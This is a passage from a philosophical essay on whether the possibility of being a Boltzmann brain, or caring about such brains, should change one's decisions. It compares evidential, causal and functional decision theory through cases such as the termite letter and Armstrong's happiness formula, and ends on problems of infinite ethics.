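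Pruss (2022), in *Boltzmann brain blackouts*, instead uses the waiting test against the theory that Boltzmann brains greatly outnumber ordinary brains. Most Boltzmann brains would form in a little bubble of oxygen and die once it dispersed, so the theory predicts that you are about to black out. If you wait a moment and don't, you have strong evidence against the theory. Pruss accepts that some Boltzmann brains would be long-lived, but says they would be much rarer than short-lived ones. If there are infinitely many of both, he says, you can't call either more common, but then you also can't say that Boltzmann brains outnumber ordinary ones.

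A commenter objected that you haven't blacked out because you have only just come into existence. Pruss answered that a Boltzmann brain would probably be clear-headed for a small fraction of a second and spend the rest of its life fading, so if you were one, you should expect to be fading already. He also advised forgetting the "fancy sceptical stuff" and using the ordinary scientific method. His first answer is better because it depends on how things seem to you now, while the second requires you to trust your memory of having waited.

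Yudkowsky uses both kinds of evidence in his 2026 post: you see orderly letters on a screen, and they don't dissolve a moment later. In the comments on *Boltzmann brains, like Doomsday, require no explaining*, a reply to that post, one person proposed waiting fifteen seconds as a test. Another raised the objection about memory again, answering that you could be a Boltzmann brain that only believes it has waited.

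Schwitzgebel's point about starting odds may also defeat the test of the theory. In the comments on his post, a reader called dshiller argued, much as Elga later did, that your coherent thoughts are evidence against a universe full of Boltzmann brains, most of which would experience only static. Schwitzgebel compared this to a contest in which one of the 1,000 people in a New York audience is the winner. If you are in the audience, you can't conclude that you have probably won just because you would almost certainly be at home if you had lost.

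The reader agreed that you can't infer that you are ordinary if you already know there are many Boltzmann brains, but held that without that knowledge you can infer that there aren't many. The reader's example was a choice between two gods. A good god would make a few people, all of them happy. A bad god would make a vast number of people, almost all of them miserable, but the tiny fraction who were happy would still outnumber everyone in the good god's world. The reader suggested that if all you know is that you are happy, you have a powerful reason to believe in the good god. Schwitzgebel found the case interesting and thought the answer might depend on which observers you compare yourself with.

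If you treat yourself as a random draw from everyone in the world, waiting and not blacking out, as in Pruss's test, lowers your credence in universe B. That lowers P_B, so you should lift the weights. Under FNC, the test gives you no evidence against universe B, because that universe is almost certain to contain a mind with your exact data, including the memory of waiting and not blacking out. The test therefore gives no reason to reconsider to the person who would choose a moment's pleasure over 10⁴⁰ lives, since that person reasons by FNC.

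### Small doubts

Even if you reject universe B, you might keep a small credence that you are a Boltzmann brain. In *1% Skepticism* (2015), Schwitzgebel recommends a credence of roughly 0.1% to 1% that some radically sceptical possibility is true, counting dreams and short-lived simulations as well as Boltzmann brains. At P_B = 0.01, weights are the better choice if their later benefit is more than about 1% larger than the pleasure of chocolate, so doubts of this size matter only when two options are almost equally good.

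Schwitzgebel describes a Sunday in his garden when he was undecided between reading Borges and pulling weeds. He gives reading a value of 2 now and 1 later, and weeding −1 now and 4 later, so each totals 3. He then assumes a 1% chance that some sceptical possibility is true, in which case the later value has only a 50% chance of arriving. This lowers reading to 2.995 and weeding to 2.980, so he read the Borges. He admits that a Boltzmann brain probably wouldn't last long enough to finish the first sentence, so dreams and short-lived simulations account for nearly all of the difference.

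## What if you care about the happiness of all Boltzmann brains?

Boltzmann brains could matter to your choice because you care about their happiness, as well as because you might be one. Armstrong opens *Boltzmann brain decision theory* by asking whether, if many Boltzmann brains are copies of you, you have a duty to be as happy as possible so that they are happy too. A copy could match any moment of your life, so the duty would seem to apply all the time. Some people doubt that you can cheer yourself up by trying, but Armstrong notes that you can certainly make yourself sad, and could at least avoid doing that.

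Armstrong answers that your being happy only changes which of these brains are your copies, not how many of them are happy. Suppose 1,000 brains form with your memories up to a minute ago, and chance puts 600 of them in a good mood and 400 in a bad one. The 600 match you if you are in a good mood, and the 400 match you if you are in a bad one, but 600 brains are happy either way.

Armstrong calls the mistake a standard error of evidential decision theories, which recommend the act that would be the best news. But an evidential decision theorist makes this mistake only if they want their copies in particular to be happy. If they care about all 1,000 brains and already know that 600 are happy, they learn nothing new about the total from their own good mood.

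### The termite letter

Armstrong compares the mistake to paying in the XOR blackmail problem, where "XOR" means that exactly one of two statements is true. Soares and Fallenstein's *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015) gives an early version, in which a share-trading AI wastes $100 million after receiving an honest researcher's message, because paying would be evidence against a possible scandal. Yudkowsky and Soares's *Functional Decision Theory* (2017) replaces the scandal with termites.

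Suppose there is a 1% chance that your house has termites, which would cost you £100,000. An honest and infallible predictor finds out whether you have them and works out what you would do if you received a letter demanding £1,000. The predictor sends the letter only if exactly one of two statements is true: you have termites, or you will pay. The letter explains all this. Should you pay?

| | Termites (1%) | No termites (99%) | Expected cost |
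|---|---|---|---|
| Policy of paying | No letter, lose £100,000 | Letter, lose £1,000 | £1,990 |
| Policy of refusing | Letter, lose £100,000 | No letter, lose nothing | £1,000 |

Termites cost you £1,000 in expectation under either policy. Paying adds £990 to that and protects nothing.

Once you have the letter, you should pay under EDT. If you pay, you can infer that you have no termites and have lost only £1,000, while if you refuse, you can infer that you have lost £100,000. Under CDT, you should refuse, because paying won't remove any termites. You should also refuse under FDT, because your decision procedure affects when you get the letter but not whether you have termites. In *termite dilemma*, Yudkowsky objects to the word "blackmail" because the predictor didn't put the termites there. For people who refuse to pay, the letter is a free and valuable warning.

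Armstrong argues that paying determines whether you live in a world where the letter arrives, just as being happy determines which brains match you. The number of infested houses stays the same, and so does the number of unhappy brains.

Isaacs and Levinstein (2024), in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, agree that XOR blackmail counts against EDT, but they offer a case that needs no exotic predictor. Kidnappers toss a coin and will torture John if it lands tails. In each of two rounds he sees a coloured light, which has a 90% chance of being red after tails and a 10% chance after heads. Whenever he sees red, he can pay $1 to make sure any later light is red too. The kidnappers erase his memory between rounds, and he knows he'll make the same choice each time he sees red.

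If John doesn't pay, seeing red means a 90% chance of torture. If he does pay, this may be the second round, and the light may be red only because he rigged it, so the chance seems lower. Under EDT he should therefore pay, even though his dollar only makes the warning less reliable. Isaacs and Levinstein acknowledge that these probabilities depend on a disputed view about how to update when you don't know which round you are in.

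EDT has a possible defence in the termite case. Treutlein (2017), in *Anthropic uncertainty in the Evidential Blackmail*, argues that if a predictor simulates you, you can't tell whether you are the real person or the simulation. You then have to reason more impartially, which makes EDT behave more like UDT. The defence doesn't directly apply to Boltzmann brains, because they form by chance and nobody is using them to predict you.

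### Brains that decide as you do

Armstrong thinks the answer changes if there are long-lived, identical copies of you and you care about their total happiness. Then you have a strong reason to cheer yourself up, because your copies use the same reasoning as you to decide.

Yudkowsky and Soares explain the difference with calculators. Two working calculators on opposite sides of the universe will give the same answer to the same sum, although neither affects the other. If both are pink, that is a coincidence, and if one had been green, the other would still be pink. A mood that a Boltzmann brain has by chance is like the colour, while a decision to cheer up is like the answer, provided the brain works it out as you do and lasts long enough to feel the result.

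For someone who follows FDT and wants as much total happiness as possible, Armstrong gives the value of an action a as

U(a) + H(a) + Σ P(b)·H_b(a_b), summed over every brain b in B_a

U(a) is what the ordinary you can expect action a to achieve in the world, and H(a) is the happiness the ordinary you can expect from it, as in Armstrong's formula for CDT. The other symbols concern the Boltzmann brains.

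- B_a is the set of Boltzmann brains that take action a if and only if you do. They don't have to be copies of you.
- P(b) is the probability that brain b exists, not the probability that you are b.
- a_b is the fact that b takes action a, and H_b(a_b) is b's happiness if it does.

The full formula also includes the effect of each brain's action on what you want in the world. Armstrong again drops this term for short-lived brains.

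If there are only two options, a brain that takes one exactly when you do must also take the other exactly when you do. So you add up the happiness of the same brains for both options, which avoids the mistake of counting only the happy ones.

Suppose you can spend the next ten seconds on either a pleasant thought or a tedious but useful one. The pleasant thought gives 1 unit of happiness to any mind that has it. The useful thought gives 10 units, but only later and only to an ordinary observer.

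| Expected number of linked brains | Pleasant thought | Useful thought |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 10 |
| 5 | 6 | 10 |
| 20 | 21 | 10 |

An expected number of 20 could mean 1,000 possible brains, each with a 2% chance of existing. The pleasant thought is better whenever the expected number is above nine.

If nearly all of these brains have false memories of lives quite unlike yours, your credence that you are a Boltzmann brain might be only one in a thousand. Under CDT the useful thought would then win by 9.99 to 1. But that credence doesn't appear in the FDT formula, so being confident that you are ordinary is no reason to ignore the Boltzmann brains. This is the opposite of the unqualified advice in *Anthropics made easy?*.

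In *Anthropics without Reference Classes*, Tomasik reaches a similar position by suggesting that you think of yourself as all your copies at once. Tomasik adds that you should act as if the universe is very large, because your choices would then do more good.

### How much could the brains outweigh?

In Carroll's universe B, the expected number of long-lived brains is about e^(10¹²²), even if you count only exact copies of you. Multiplying that number by a one-in-a-million credence in universe B makes no visible difference to it. A prior probability of exactly zero would remove these brains from the sum, but a "nearly zero" one would have to be below about e^(−10¹²²) to make their contribution negligible.

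In *On infinite ethics*, Carlsmith uses "fanaticism" to mean accepting extreme losses for a tiny probability of a big enough benefit. Armstrong's formula leads to fanaticism unless you limit how much the brains' happiness can count.

The result also depends on adding happiness up, and averaging it can give a different answer, as in the Sleeping Beauty bet that Armstrong analysed. Suppose someone wants to raise average happiness and gives equal credence to universe B and to a small universe with 10¹¹ observers. The useful thought raises the average in the small universe by 9 × 10⁻¹¹ more than the pleasant one does. The pleasant thought would be the better choice only if more than about one in 11 billion of the minds in universe B were linked to this person. Few randomly assembled brains are likely to be thinking about decision theory, so the useful thought is probably still the better choice.

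Even if you reject FDT, you may still have to count the happiness of all the linked brains. MacAskill, Vallinder and colleagues argue in *The Evidentialist's Wager* that if you are unsure which decision theory is right, you should give more weight to the one with more at stake. For an altruist, other agents who choose alike raise the stakes under EDT or FDT but not under CDT. In their example, a 1% credence in EDT is enough to make following EDT the right choice if your choice makes each of 1,025 other agents 1% more likely to choose the same way. In the choice between thoughts, someone with 99% credence in CDT and 1% in FDT should pick the pleasant thought if they expect more than 900 linked brains.

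MacAskill and colleagues assume that agents who tend to choose as you do outnumber those who tend to do the opposite. That is reasonable for people and for aliens who reason similarly, but less so for brains assembled by chance. Unlike an exact copy, a brain that matches yours only loosely might be wired so that deciding to cheer up makes it miserable. You would have to subtract such brains from the sum.

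It is also hard to tell which brains are linked to you. Under FDT, you consider what would happen if your decision procedure gave a different answer, but a procedure's answer is a mathematical fact and couldn't have been different. Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory*, objects that we have no good model for supposing something impossible. It is unclear, for example, whether a procedure that gave another answer to this problem would also give another answer to a slightly different one. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that this is the main drawback of FDT, though they point out that mathematicians reason comfortably about claims that may turn out to be impossible. The difficulty hardly matters for exact copies, but FDT doesn't yet settle whether to count a brain that follows most of your reasoning and remembers another life.

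### When should you cheer yourself up?

Armstrong ends with advice for people of limited rationality whose altruism and probabilities make the brains' happiness their main consideration. An ideal agent would apply FDT, think about the brains and decide to be happy, and every linked brain would do the same. An ordinary person's decision to be happy helps the brains only when that person is also reasoning this way. Armstrong therefore advises cheering yourself up for the brains' sake only while you are thinking about them as an altruist who uses UDT, which he suggests might be "right now".

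Becoming happier in general, more altruistic, or more consistent in using UDT doesn't help the brains, because these changes affect which brains resemble you, not how many are happy. Armstrong finds it more surprising that getting better at cheering yourself up doesn't help either. Chance determines how good each brain is at this, and the decision you share with them is only to be as happy as you can manage. Similarly, thinking about Boltzmann brains more often doesn't help them, because your habits don't affect how many of them have the thought.

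One commenter disagreed, arguing that an altruist who follows FDT should always think happy thoughts, even when not thinking about Boltzmann brains or decision theory. The commenter accepted that some brains will make each possible choice whatever you do, but argued that random fluctuations produce simpler minds more often. Yours is probably one of the simpler ones, so your choice determines what the largest group does.

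Armstrong argued that a brain's mass affects its probability far more than its entropy does. The commenter replied that even a small effect would be enough, since among brains of the same mass, those with higher entropy would be more common. "Higher-entropy" then replaces "simpler" in the argument. Armstrong doesn't appear to have answered.

The dispute depends on whether your mood results from the shared procedure when you aren't thinking about the question, not on the size of the group. If 300 of 1,000 brains follow the same procedure as you, deciding to cheer up makes those 300 happier, even if another group has 700. But if no brain's mood depends on that procedure, belonging to the largest group doesn't help.

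For an ideal agent who reconsiders everything at every moment, the link might extend to moods, and then the commenter is right. But someone absorbed in washing the dishes isn't working out what mood to be in, and neither are the brains that match them. Resolving in the morning to be cheerful all day doesn't help either. The brains that share the resolution will be gone before they can carry it out, and whether the brains that match the person washing up that evening are cheerful is a matter of chance. The link therefore seems to cover deliberate decisions and what follows from them within a brain's short life, but not moods in general, which supports Armstrong's narrower advice.

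### If the sum is infinite

Arel's *Momentism* advises Boltzmann brains to enjoy the next moment. It also gives a moral reason to do so, since your choice may be evidence of what infinitely many brains of the same kind are choosing. Arel concludes that whenever you think you might be a Boltzmann brain, you should relax and enjoy the moment, and that you might create infinite value by doing so.

Arel and Armstrong both recommend cheering up while you are thinking about Boltzmann brains. But Arel's reason is evidential, and it works only for brains that decide by the same reasoning as you. If the other brains are merely similar to you, it repeats the mistake about copies.

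There might well be infinitely many Boltzmann brains. *Are there Boltzmann brains in the vacuum?* (Davenport and Olum, 2010) notes that in many models of a universe with infinite size or duration, they are infinitely more common than ordinary people. If a pleasant thought gives each linked brain 1 unit of happiness and a useful thought gives it nothing, the pleasant thought is infinitely better, however much good the useful one would do on Earth. If the useful thought instead gives each brain half a unit, both totals are infinite and you can't use the formula to decide which thought is better.

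*Infinite Ethics* (Bostrom, 2011) describes a related problem. If the universe already contains infinite happiness and infinite misery, the total is undefined and no finite benefit changes it, so every act seems equally good. One response is to care about how much you add instead of the total, but that doesn't help here, because under FDT what you add may also be infinite. Carlsmith makes a similar point about EDT, under which every papercut adds infinite pain.

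MacAskill and colleagues discuss a way to compare such acts. One act is better than another if it has a higher expected value in every sufficiently large region around you. In the example with half a unit, the pleasant thought is worth 1 + N in a region with N linked brains, and the useful one is worth 10 + N/2. The pleasant thought is therefore better in every region with more than 18 linked brains.

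Under this rule, the answer depends on where the brains are. If brains that did the opposite were always closer to you than brains that did the same, the ranking could reverse, even though the same minds existed and were just as happy. That conflicts with the Pareto principle, which holds that a world is at least as good as another if it contains the same individuals and each is at least as well off. But MacAskill and colleagues report that keeping the principle, together with some other plausible assumptions, makes many infinite worlds impossible to compare. An altruist in an eternal universe might then be unable to use Armstrong's formula to decide what to do.
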